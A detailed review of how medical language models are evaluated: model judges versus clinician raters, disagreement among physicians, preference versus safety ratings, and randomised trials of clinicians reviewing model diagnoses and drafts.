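*MeditronFO* found even larger differences in the other direction. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 22.8 on HealthBench Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The same model scored 34.4 with Gemma-4-31B as the judge and 50.2 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. In ClinAlign, physicians' corrections to rubrics added only 1.7 points on this test, so changing the judge can easily shift scores by more than the effect researchers want to measure.

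Gemma-4-31B was a lenient grader even though it had done slightly better than the physicians in HealthBench's check. That check covers only the general criteria that HealthBench uses across many conversations. Gemma-4-31B was stricter than GPT-4.1 on those criteria but more lenient on the ones written for a single conversation.

Comparisons between models are safer. Fang and colleagues used four judges to rescore the same conversations from eight models. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same, although one judge put a different model first.

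### Choosing and training a judge

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge. *MeditronFO* tested its judge models on 576 pairs of answers on which all the clinicians had agreed. Gemma-4-31B matched the clinicians' verdict on 76.4% of pairs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model in general, matched it on 65.5%. Ties caused some of the disagreement. On the 495 pairs where both the clinicians and Gemma-4-31B picked a winner, they agreed 86.1% of the time.

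Gemma-4-31B's agreement with the clinicians was lower for safety (kappa 0.31) than for clinical soundness, fit to the setting, confidence and clarity (0.57 to 0.61). The clinicians agreed no better with each other on safety, so it isn't clear what standard a better judge would have matched.

Training a judge model on clinicians' labels can improve it. Zheng and colleagues' Qwen3-8B judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against the other, up from 0.782 and 0.771 before training. The team tested it on answers from models it hadn't seen in training, but these seem to have been answers to the same 250 cases. If so, the judge had already learned how physicians apply those criteria, and the gain would probably be smaller on new criteria.

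### Errors that model judges miss

For patients, it matters most whether a model judge catches the dangerous answers. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) had 12 physicians grade the risk of 840 model-written texts, from none to high. The researchers had told the models to put errors of varying severity into about three quarters of the texts. They then trained several judges on synthetic examples, a method they call MedVAL.

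On 90 texts that more than one physician had graded, GPT-4o's grading was statistically no worse than a single physician's, within a margin of five points. Training raised GPT-4o's F1 on the four risk levels from 0.545 to 0.587. But the share of unsafe texts it caught fell from 83.5% to 79.2%, because the trained judge was more likely to call a text safe.

If a hospital used the trained judge on 1,000 texts, 100 of them unsafe, the judge would catch 79 of the unsafe texts and miss 21. It would also flag about 85 of the 900 safe texts, so more than half of its warnings would be false. A hospital might reasonably prefer the untrained judge, despite its lower overall score.

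GPT-5 missed a similar share of failures in the study by Zeng and colleagues. It agreed with the clinicians on 256 of the 300 answers, but it passed 172 answers as complete where they passed 156. These totals imply that it passed 30 of the 144 answers the clinicians failed, about a fifth, and failed 14 that they passed. The clinicians also judged 61 of those 144 answers clinically wrong, but Zeng and colleagues don't report how many of the 61 GPT-5 passed.

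The *MeditronFO* team ran a small audit of this kind on its training data. One clinician read 60 items from an early version and rejected 10 of them, or 16.7%. The team then had two model judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, look for the same problems:

| Problem | Found by the clinician | Of these, found by Gemini | Of these, found by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
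| Hallucination (invented information) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ambiguous question | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The judges looked much better on broader measures. Their ratings on MOOVE's five criteria agreed with the clinician's at kappas of 0.61 and 0.47. If the team had screened out items with low ratings, Gemini's ratings would have removed nine of the ten rejected items but also 17 of the 50 good ones, and Gemma's would have removed eight rejected items and 11 good ones.

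Average agreement can hide such misses because serious errors are rare, so a judge can agree with the clinician on most items by reporting no errors. Gemini's kappa for hallucinations was 0.20, which implies three false alarms besides its one correct catch. It therefore agreed with the clinician on 54 of the 60 items (90%), whereas a judge that never reported a hallucination would have agreed on 56.

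Kappa corrects for this when researchers calculate it separately for each kind of error. More often they report one figure for overall quality, which mixes rare dangerous mistakes with common issues such as clarity.

The audit is too small to show how often the judges miss errors in general. A judge that catches half of all hallucinations would find one or none out of four about 31% of the time. The clinician may also have missed or misjudged some items, since nobody else checked them.

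The team fixed the faults the clinician had found, then had the two judges screen 200 items from each of the four parts of the final data. Gemini flagged 12.2% of items and Gemma 9.7%, weighted by the size of each part. Their rates were much further apart for the synthetic vignettes, where Gemini flagged 24.0% and Gemma 9.0%. The team left the flagged items in the data and doesn't report a clinician's audit of the final version, so the real error rate is unknown.

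To find errors that the judges miss, a clinician has to read items the judges passed. If 1% of those items contain a serious error, reading 300 at random gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At five minutes each, that would take 25 hours.

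## How far clinicians agree with each other, with patients and with their own safety ratings

Developers use clinicians' judgement as the standard for training medical models and for checking model judges. But if two doctors would judge an answer differently, the "right" label depends on which one the developer asked, and the disagreement carries over into the model.

If doctors differ more or less at random, their differences largely cancel out over thousands of labels, and a model can still learn what most doctors want. But if they share a preference, such as one for long answers, more labels only reinforce it in the model. Agreement rates are therefore an imperfect measure of how useful the labels are for training.

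### How often physicians agree

In ClinAlign (Lyu and colleagues), three physicians compared each pair of answers. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average (0.552 + 0.448 ÷ 3). Choosing at random between two answers would give 50% agreement. The paper reports an overall kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.47, and 0.42 to 0.51 between individual physicians. With only two possible labels, 70% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.40, so perhaps the physicians could also call a tie.

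The team used the majority's choice as the label. A second panel from the same pool of doctors would often have chosen differently, and the share of split votes gives a rough idea of how often:

- If every pair was equally hard, each physician would pick the more popular answer about 82% of the time, and the second panel would reverse 16% of the labels.
- If some pairs were obvious and the others were pure coin tosses, about 60% would be coin tosses. The second panel would reverse half of those, or 30% of all labels.

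So between about 1,100 and 2,100 of the 7,034 labels might depend on who was on the panel.

HealthBench has far more data on disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians marked each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Corrected for chance, agreement comes to a kappa of a little under 0.4, much the same as in ClinAlign, although the raw figure looks better. The correction is large because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two raters guessing in that proportion would agree 65% of the time.

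Differences in how strict physicians were overall accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion accounted for another 15.8%, and Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. Some of that 81.8% must reflect physicians agreeing that some answers were better than others, because the analysis had no separate term for an answer's quality. Most of it is probably real disagreement about particular cases, which neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the answer predicted well.

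They did find one cause that test writers could address. When a question was ambiguous or lacked facts that the user could have supplied, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Uncertainty in the medicine itself didn't change the odds. Doctors apparently agree fairly well on how to handle a question that has no clear answer, but fill in missing facts differently. Adding those facts to test questions would remove only a little of the disagreement, since this factor explained about 3% of the variation. It would also make the test less realistic, because patients often leave things out.

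Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of physicians in China who had marked the same 82,500 criteria. One group had 90 members, 80 of them residents, and the other had 45, all attending physicians or more senior. The two groups' agreement averaged 0.772 on macro-F1, ranging from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers. The team attributes the low figures to answers that were broadly sensible but left warning signs, limits on a drug's use or follow-up plans implicit, since some doctors give credit for implied points and others want them spelled out.

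The number of graders may also explain some of this range. In the senior group, 21 to 31 physicians graded each of the four models with the highest agreement, while 4 to 12 graded each of the others. One or two unusual graders could have lowered the agreement figures for those other models.

Physicians also differ about what an answer should include. Zheng and colleagues had physicians from leading hospitals answer 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians found that the answers met only 34% of the criteria written for those cases. This suggests that a physician-written rubric describes one thorough answer rather than the answer most physicians would give. It doesn't mean that two thirds of each answer was wrong, since a short, sensible reply will miss many of 30 criteria.

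A more standard rating form might reduce disagreement between clinicians, but it won't eliminate it. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had 23 experts refine a form over three rounds. It rates ten areas, including accuracy, safety and empathy, on a four-point scale. Fifteen clinicians then used it to rate 250 items, mostly AI-generated answers, letters, images and videos. Two clinicians gave the same score 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. When the four points were reduced to "agree" and "disagree", they matched 59% to 80% of the time.

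Cornelisse and colleagues also report values of 0.49 to 0.80 for Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected agreement statistic that gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement on the same ratings can therefore look poor or good depending on the statistic. The raters were all investigators on the study, so they probably understood the form better than most future users will.

### Doctors, lay users and parents

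Physicians in ClinAlign agreed with ordinary users on 60 to 64% of pairs, while two physicians agreed with each other on about 70%. Much of the apparent disagreement between doctors and the public would therefore also appear between two doctors.

The gap may be wider when the answer is meant for a family. Han tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, using 50 summaries that GPT-4o mini wrote from daily notes in a children's heart intensive-care unit at Stanford. Each summary described how a child's condition or treatment had changed. Two cardiologists and two parents of heart patients read each summary alongside the original note. On a scale from 1 to 4, parents gave average scores between 3.25 and 3.36 on three questions about helpfulness. The cardiologists averaged 2.97 when asked how helpful the summary would be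 to a family (P = .007 for the difference).

Parents are better judges of what helps them than the doctors, who had to guess. A developer who asked only the doctors would have underestimated how helpful the summaries were. But the cardiologists also scored the summaries 3.04 for completeness and 2.96 for how little revision they needed, which means many left something out or needed changes. A parent with no medical training would often miss these problems, even with the original note to hand. Developers therefore need doctors to check the content and parents to judge whether it helps.

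The parents in this study may have been unusually easy to satisfy, because they were more comfortable with language models than the doctors were and were reading about other people's children. The model was told to write at a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, but its summaries were at a level between tenth and eleventh grade. Parents with weaker reading skills might have found them much less helpful.

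### What clinicians prefer and what they rate as safe

Clinicians can also seem to disagree with themselves. On MOOVE, the platform that supplied vignettes for *MeditronFO*, a clinician sees two models' answers to a case without knowing which models wrote them. The clinician picks the better answer and scores both from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, where −1 or −2 means a clinically meaningful failure.

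*I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers 18,685 preferences from 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. *Preferred, Not Safer* is a fuller version with 26,804 preferences. Both conclude that ranking models by preference does not rank them by safety.

The comparison between models supports this. Clinicians liked gpt-oss-120b best, but 18.0% of its harmlessness scores were failures. The rate was 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they ranked second, and 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which they ranked second to last. Across the 12 models with published figures, the correlation between the preference and harmlessness rankings is about 0.06, or almost none. A chart in the same paper gives −0.64, but the published failure rates don't reproduce that figure.

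The models didn't all answer the same cases. Clinicians gave image cases only to models that could read images. In cases built around an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, so a model could have a poor safety record mainly because it got harder cases.

A cleaner test uses the 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and also scored both. The team reports how often the preferred answer scored lower than the rejected one, and how often it scored no higher. The rest of the table follows from those two figures:

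| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Scored the same | Scored lower | Higher, where the scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

When clinicians rated one answer as safer than the other, they nearly always preferred the safer one. The team emphasises that 39 to 46% of votes "carry no positive safety signal", but nearly all of those were ties on safety, where a clinician can reasonably choose on other grounds.

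The last column probably overstates how well clinicians' preferences match their safety ratings, since someone who likes an answer tends to score it higher on everything. Even at 4%, a training set of 7,000 pairs would contain about 280 labels that train the model to prefer the more harmful answer.

The preferred answers also tended to be longer. The team measured how well features of the answers explained the clinicians' choices, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance. The safety scores alone reached 0.551, length, clarity and completeness together reached 0.588, and all the features combined reached 0.731, so the two groups overlap a lot in what they explain. The team calls length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, which seems right for length but less so for completeness, because an answer that omits a dangerous drug interaction is both incomplete and unsafe.

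Preferences are relative, which is their main weakness. A clinician who picks the less dangerous of two dangerous answers produces the same kind of label as one who picks the better of two excellent answers. A model can therefore top a preference ranking and still fail often. As the MOOVE team notes, collecting more votes makes the ranking more certain but doesn't make it a measure of safety.

The team suggests reversing a clinician's vote before ranking the models if the clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This changes the ranking, but it can reverse at most about 6% of the scored votes, so the models that moved were probably already close together. Publishing each model's failure rate on a shared set of cases would be more useful.

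### What raters know about an answer's source

Raters may mark an answer up or down if they know a model wrote it. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect at a hospital in Israel. Five physicians put 25 real clinical dilemmas to three models and rated the replies. They then submitted 25 new dilemmas and rated the answers without knowing whether a model or a human researcher had written them.

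The median rating of the models' answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90). But the second stage also used different dilemmas, and researchers rather than the physicians questioned the models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of blinding. Five physicians could also be too few to detect a modest effect.

More worryingly, Ben Shitrit and colleagues found that 65% of the sources cited by OpenAI's o1 didn't exist, while OpenEvidence, a model built for clinicians, invented none. The physicians were about equally satisfied with both, presumably because they didn't look the sources up. A larger panel that didn't check the sources would have missed the same errors.

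Hiding the source of answers from raters also works badly when the answers look different. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), six Kenyan family physicians rated answers to 507 vignettes based on cases that local nurses had described. The answers came from five models and 51 Kenyan doctors, most with less than a year's experience. The doctors' answers had a median of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. The raters could probably often guess which were which, as the researchers acknowledge.

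The panel rated the models far higher than the doctors. On alignment with guidelines, for example, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 out of 5 and the doctors 2.86. Yet two panel members rating the same answer agreed poorly, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.55. This is probably partly because nearly all the models' answers got high scores, as Canvas Medical's later notes did, and kappa tends to be low when scores bunch near the top.

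The low kappas don't overturn the result, because random differences between raters average out over 507 vignettes, though a shared preference for thorough answers would not. The doctors did worst on leaving out critical information (2.58), the measure on which short answers are at the greatest disadvantage. They were also writing for a nurse who already knew the basics, while the models had been told to act as a professor of primary care. The models' answers may well have been better, as the panel judged, but the size of the gap partly reflects these different instructions.

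### Local raters

Raters who work in the same health system can notice problems that outsiders would miss, such as a recommended drug that no local clinic stocks. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), six senior local doctors in Rwanda rated answers to questions from community health workers. The researchers worked with local stakeholders to add items on local context and demographic bias to the rating form. The best model, Gemini 2, still beat Rwandan general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points out of 5.

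The doctors rated most answers in English, but 105 of the questions were in Kinyarwanda throughout. A panel working only in English would have missed that the models scored slightly lower on these questions, by about 0.15 points, and that Meditron-70B produced nothing usable.

These two studies are good evidence that local doctors, and not only American ones, rate language models highly. They can't show whether local raters judge differently from outsiders, because neither study had a foreign panel rate the same answers. That experiment would be easy to run, since both teams have released their data.

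### When a company chooses the raters

A developer's choice of test can matter as much as its choice of raters. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) describes a test by John Snow Labs, which trains its own medical models. Doctors compared answers from the company's models and GPT-4o without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the company's 8-billion-parameter model 45 to 92% more often on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, or in 59 to 66% of comparisons, ignoring ties. On open-ended medical questions, the models did about equally well.

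The blinding was sensible, and the doctors wrote 500 new test cases so that no model could have seen them in training. But the company assembled the panel, picked the tasks, and made conciseness one of the three criteria. Longer answers tended to win on MOOVE, but the same answers might lose in a test that rewards brevity, even though the doctors in both tests were honest and blinded. Such a test clearly favors a small model that its developer has tuned for short clinical summaries.

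A more convincing version would have an outside group choose the tasks and criteria before seeing any model's answers.

### What to do when clinicians disagree

Developers mostly settle disagreement by majority vote, as in ClinAlign. This is easy and gives every item a clear label, but it treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous vote. When GPT-5.1 drafted the ClinAlign rubrics, it received both answers and the majority's choice but not the vote split, so it might have had no information about the dissenting doctor's concerns.

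Losing the minority view is most dangerous in safety ratings, because the one doctor who objects may be the only one who noticed a fatal dose. A developer could instead flag an answer if any of three doctors objects, but this produces more false alarms. If each doctor wrongly objects to 5% of safe answers, and their errors are independent, the three together will flag about 14% of safe answers (1 − 0.95³).

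*Adjudication* means that raters discuss their differences or another person settles them. In the Kenyan study, panel members who were more than one point apart met to agree on a score, and another member decided if they couldn't. If they were one point apart, the lower score stood. In Rwanda, the raters also discussed differences of more than one point, and the team dropped the 18 of 524 questions on which the raters couldn't agree.

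Discussion between raters can correct simple mistakes, such as a misread lab value. But raters may also defer to a more senior or more stubborn colleague, and the final scores will make them look more united than they were. In ClinAlign, two physicians had to approve each rubric, and they agreed on all 7,034 within three rounds. That could mean the rubrics were good, or that the physicians approved some to avoid another round. Dropping unresolved questions may remove the ones on which a model's behaviour matters most. This made little difference in the Rwanda study, where only 3% of questions were unresolved.

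The third approach is to keep the disagreement and use it as information. *Preferred, Not Safer* argues that widely spread scores can indicate a vague question or a hazard that only some experts noticed, and the HealthBench analysis supports the point about vague questions. A developer could also treat a two-to-one split as a 67% preference in training, instead of a certain one.

Three votes give little information about how divided doctors are. If 90% of doctors would prefer one answer, a panel of three will still split 27% of the time, so a split may reflect a real controversy or one tired rater. More raters would help, but they are expensive; in Rwanda, each assessment cost $9.17. The model also has to give one answer eventually, because a patient who asks whether to go to hospital can't act on being told that 67% of doctors would say yes.

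For style, a majority vote is probably good enough. For safety, it makes more sense to have another clinician look whenever even one rater objects, and to spend the money for extra raters there. Developers should publish the individual votes in both cases, since they have already paid for them. Borgohain and Mariathas could trace the effect of missing context only because HealthBench's data included each physician's marks.

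## Trials of clinicians reviewing a model's output

Researchers have mostly tested use-time review with simulated cases, and in several trials they also scored the model's unreviewed answers.

### Diagnosis with and without a model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through up to six vignettes in an hour, either with their usual resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, so the physicians would have scored much higher by using its answers unchanged.

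One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to prompt the model. Everett and colleagues therefore designed their version of GPT-4 to need little prompting and to show where the doctor and the model disagreed. They tested it on the same vignettes with 70 other physicians and randomly assigned each small group to see the model's opinion either before or after giving their own.

Doctors averaged 75% with ordinary resources, and the same doctors averaged 82% when they revised their answers after seeing the model's. Different doctors, who saw the model's answers before giving their own, averaged 85%. The model alone averaged 87%. Part of the gain from 75% to 82% may come from a second look at the case, so the 85% is a fairer test of the model's effect.

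The trial was too small to detect a 3-point difference between doctors who saw the model's opinion before answering and those who saw it after. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would most affect a patient, doctors who saw the opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive before a doctor has settled on an answer. That helps only if the model is usually right. Among doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's opinion and fell in 12.

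Doctors assisted by a stronger model still did worse than the model alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave hard kidney cases to 97 doctors, mostly French kidney specialists. Their lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with a suggestion from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. Most of the gap between the assisted doctors and GPT-5 arose because the doctors didn't adopt correct suggestions. When they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected themselves in only 85 of 178 cases. Only 1 of their 69 correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

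Before seeing any suggestion, the doctors in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the other group. The gap may be due to chance, or the AI group may have tried less hard on answers they knew they could revise. Either way, comparing the AI group's answers before and after the suggestions would have put GPT-5's benefit at 32 percentage points instead of 20.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physician saw the choice of CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used, and could then change the answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though the before-and-after design may have somewhat inflated the gain. The published counts imply that CORA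 was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%.

| Trial | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
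| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout, in CORA | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The model alone has the highest score in every row, although its lead in the Everett trial could be due to chance. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) describe a similar result in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, from a 2025 trial on managing patients in which GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. They also watched 12 clinicians use language models. The clinicians mostly looked things up, picked out a detail that confirmed their view and moved on, which is one likely reason for the result.

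Experienced doctors have outperformed weaker models. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, experts did better than a system based on Llama-3.1-70B on all four parts of the task, and its help improved their work on three of them. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, board-certified radiologists listed the correct brain tumour as their first diagnosis 69.3% of the time, against 50.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48.0% for trainees. Whether a reviewer outperforms the model therefore depends on both the reviewer and the model, and models have improved a lot since these two.

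### Editing drafts in Kyoto

The best evidence that review improves a model's output comes from clinical documentation. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 21 physicians in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital to write from scratch or to edit a model's drafts. Four dropped out before starting because they lacked time. The other 17 each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients. The unedited drafts served as a model-alone group.

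Eye specialists who didn't know which group a document came from rated it from 0 to 10 (95% intervals in brackets):

| Document | Model's draft, edited by a doctor | Written by a doctor | Model's draft, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 (7.4 to 8.2) | 6.9 (6.3 to 7.6) | 6.0 (5.5 to 6.5) |
| Referral letter | 8.0 (7.6 to 8.4) | 6.8 (6.2 to 7.4) | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.8) |

Here the doctor and the model together did better than either alone. In the main analysis, edited drafts were clearly better than doctors' own documents for referral letters, but their advantage for summaries could be due to chance. The specialists also rated the documents for invented information and possible harm. The edited drafts scored higher than the doctors' own documents on nearly all the separate scales. The unedited drafts scored lowest on most scales but did about as well as the doctors' own documents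 on possible harm.

Editing a draft saved almost no time overall, about 6 seconds per patient when the estimates for summaries and referral letters are added. Doctors finished summaries 59 seconds faster with a draft, but the 95% interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. They took 53 seconds longer over referral letters, with an interval from 7 seconds faster to 113 seconds slower. Takayama and colleagues suggest that rigid templates suit summaries better than letters. The order of work may also matter. Every doctor wrote the letter straight after the summary, so those who had written the summary from scratch already knew the case and took only about three minutes over the letter.

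The quality ratings have some weaknesses:

- Only one specialist rated each case, and two of the five had written the invented records.
- The specialists often guessed which group a document came from. They recognised 76% of the summaries that doctors had written from scratch, where guessing among three groups would give 33%.
- The 48 unedited summaries came from only six records, and the researchers used a setting that makes a model's output nearly the same each time. The graders may in effect have read six drafts eight times.

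The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and fast, and its drafts were worse than the doctors' own work. A better model would leave the doctor less to fix. But even a doctor who knows less medicine than the model can check a draft against the patient's record, so this review is easier than judging a diagnosis.

### Physicians overseeing AMIE

Google tested both kinds of review at once on AMIE, its diagnostic chatbot, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). AMIE interviewed patient actors by text in 60 scenarios. It could ask questions but not offer individual advice. It then drafted a note with a diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician edited both and decided whether to send the message. For comparison, two other groups did AMIE's job under the same rules, one of early-career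 physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The reviewers didn't know who had written each draft.

After review, the first diagnosis on the list was right in 81.7% of AMIE's cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The reviewers approved 93.3% of AMIE's messages, sometimes after editing them.

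But independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The same reviewers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and the other group's in 10. Their edits evidently helped more when the first draft was weaker, as in Kyoto.

These figures may understate what the reviewers contributed. AMIE's notes were long, and reviewers often shortened them by cutting the reasons for the diagnosis, which the independent physicians may have wanted to see. Reviewers also added urgent referrals that the drafts had missed and, according to Vedadi and colleagues, consistently corrected invented details. These edits might protect a patient without improving the list of diagnoses. Even so, the independent physicians approved of the reviewers' final decisions in only half of AMIE's cases.

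Reviewing an AMIE case took about 60% as long as physicians had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study. A doctor who used AMIE this way would therefore see fewer than twice as many patients.

### When the model is wrong

Advice can correct a doctor's mistake or lead a doctor to abandon a right answer, and overall accuracy combines the two effects. Chanda and colleagues measured them separately. The wrong advice consisted of CORA's own mistakes, not planted errors. Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 decisions (64.3%) where they were wrong and CORA was right, and gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 (35.4%) where they were right and CORA was wrong.

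These rates allow a rough estimate of what would happen with a better or worse model. If doctors and the model make their mistakes independently:

change in doctors' accuracy = (1 − *d*) × *m* × 0.643 − *d* × (1 − *m*) × 0.354

Here *d* is the doctors' unaided accuracy, 0.708, and *m* is the model's accuracy. For 1,000 questions this gives:

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
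|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 169 | 25 | 85.2% | 90% |
| 70% | 131 | 75 | 76.4% | 70% |
| 50% | 94 | 125 | 67.7% | 50% |

Doctors working with the model do better than either the doctors or the model alone only when the model's accuracy is between about 57% and 81%. Below that range, the model's advice doesn't help the doctors, and above it, the model does better without them.

The limits are approximate. The lower one could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%, because the 35.4% comes from only 48 decisions. The formula also predicts that doctors would score 84% at CORA's actual accuracy, slightly above the 82.6% they achieved, partly because doctors and CORA tended to find the same questions hard. Doctors would also probably learn to distrust a model that was wrong half the time.

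*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

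*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant with thirteen Spanish family doctors, who interviewed simulated patients by voice. The assistant generated suggestions in every consultation but showed them in only some, so the study could measure how often doctors made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its suggestions. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestions and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. So most of the shared errors that looked like reliance on the assistant were coincidence, and with so few doctors the remaining 17 points could be chance.

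### Explanations and warnings

If doctors could tell good advice from bad, they could keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm. Explanations might help, and Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared several formats. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output:

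| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gain, perhaps because a radiologist could check each step against the scan. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 80.0% of the time with the five-item list. Some of these matches were probably coincidental, and each rate is based on only a few cases.

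GPT-4's answers also differed between formats. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, so its benefit may come partly from better answers rather than from better checking.

When CORA was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer even when it doesn't. Chanda and colleagues didn't control which citations looked convincing, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to this difference. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) describes, biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations.

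Warnings from other models look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again planted errors in three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the 72 physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The planted errors were probably easier for the other models to detect than mistakes those models tend to make themselves.

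### Is review a good safeguard?

The main argument for review is that a reviewer doesn't need to be more accurate than the model, because catching a fatal mistake may matter more than adding some minor ones. In the dermatology study, physicians caught 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers but rejected 67 of its 644 right ones. Compared with using CORA's answers unreviewed, review would have done more good than harm only if the mistakes it caught were, on average, more than about twice as serious as the ones it added.

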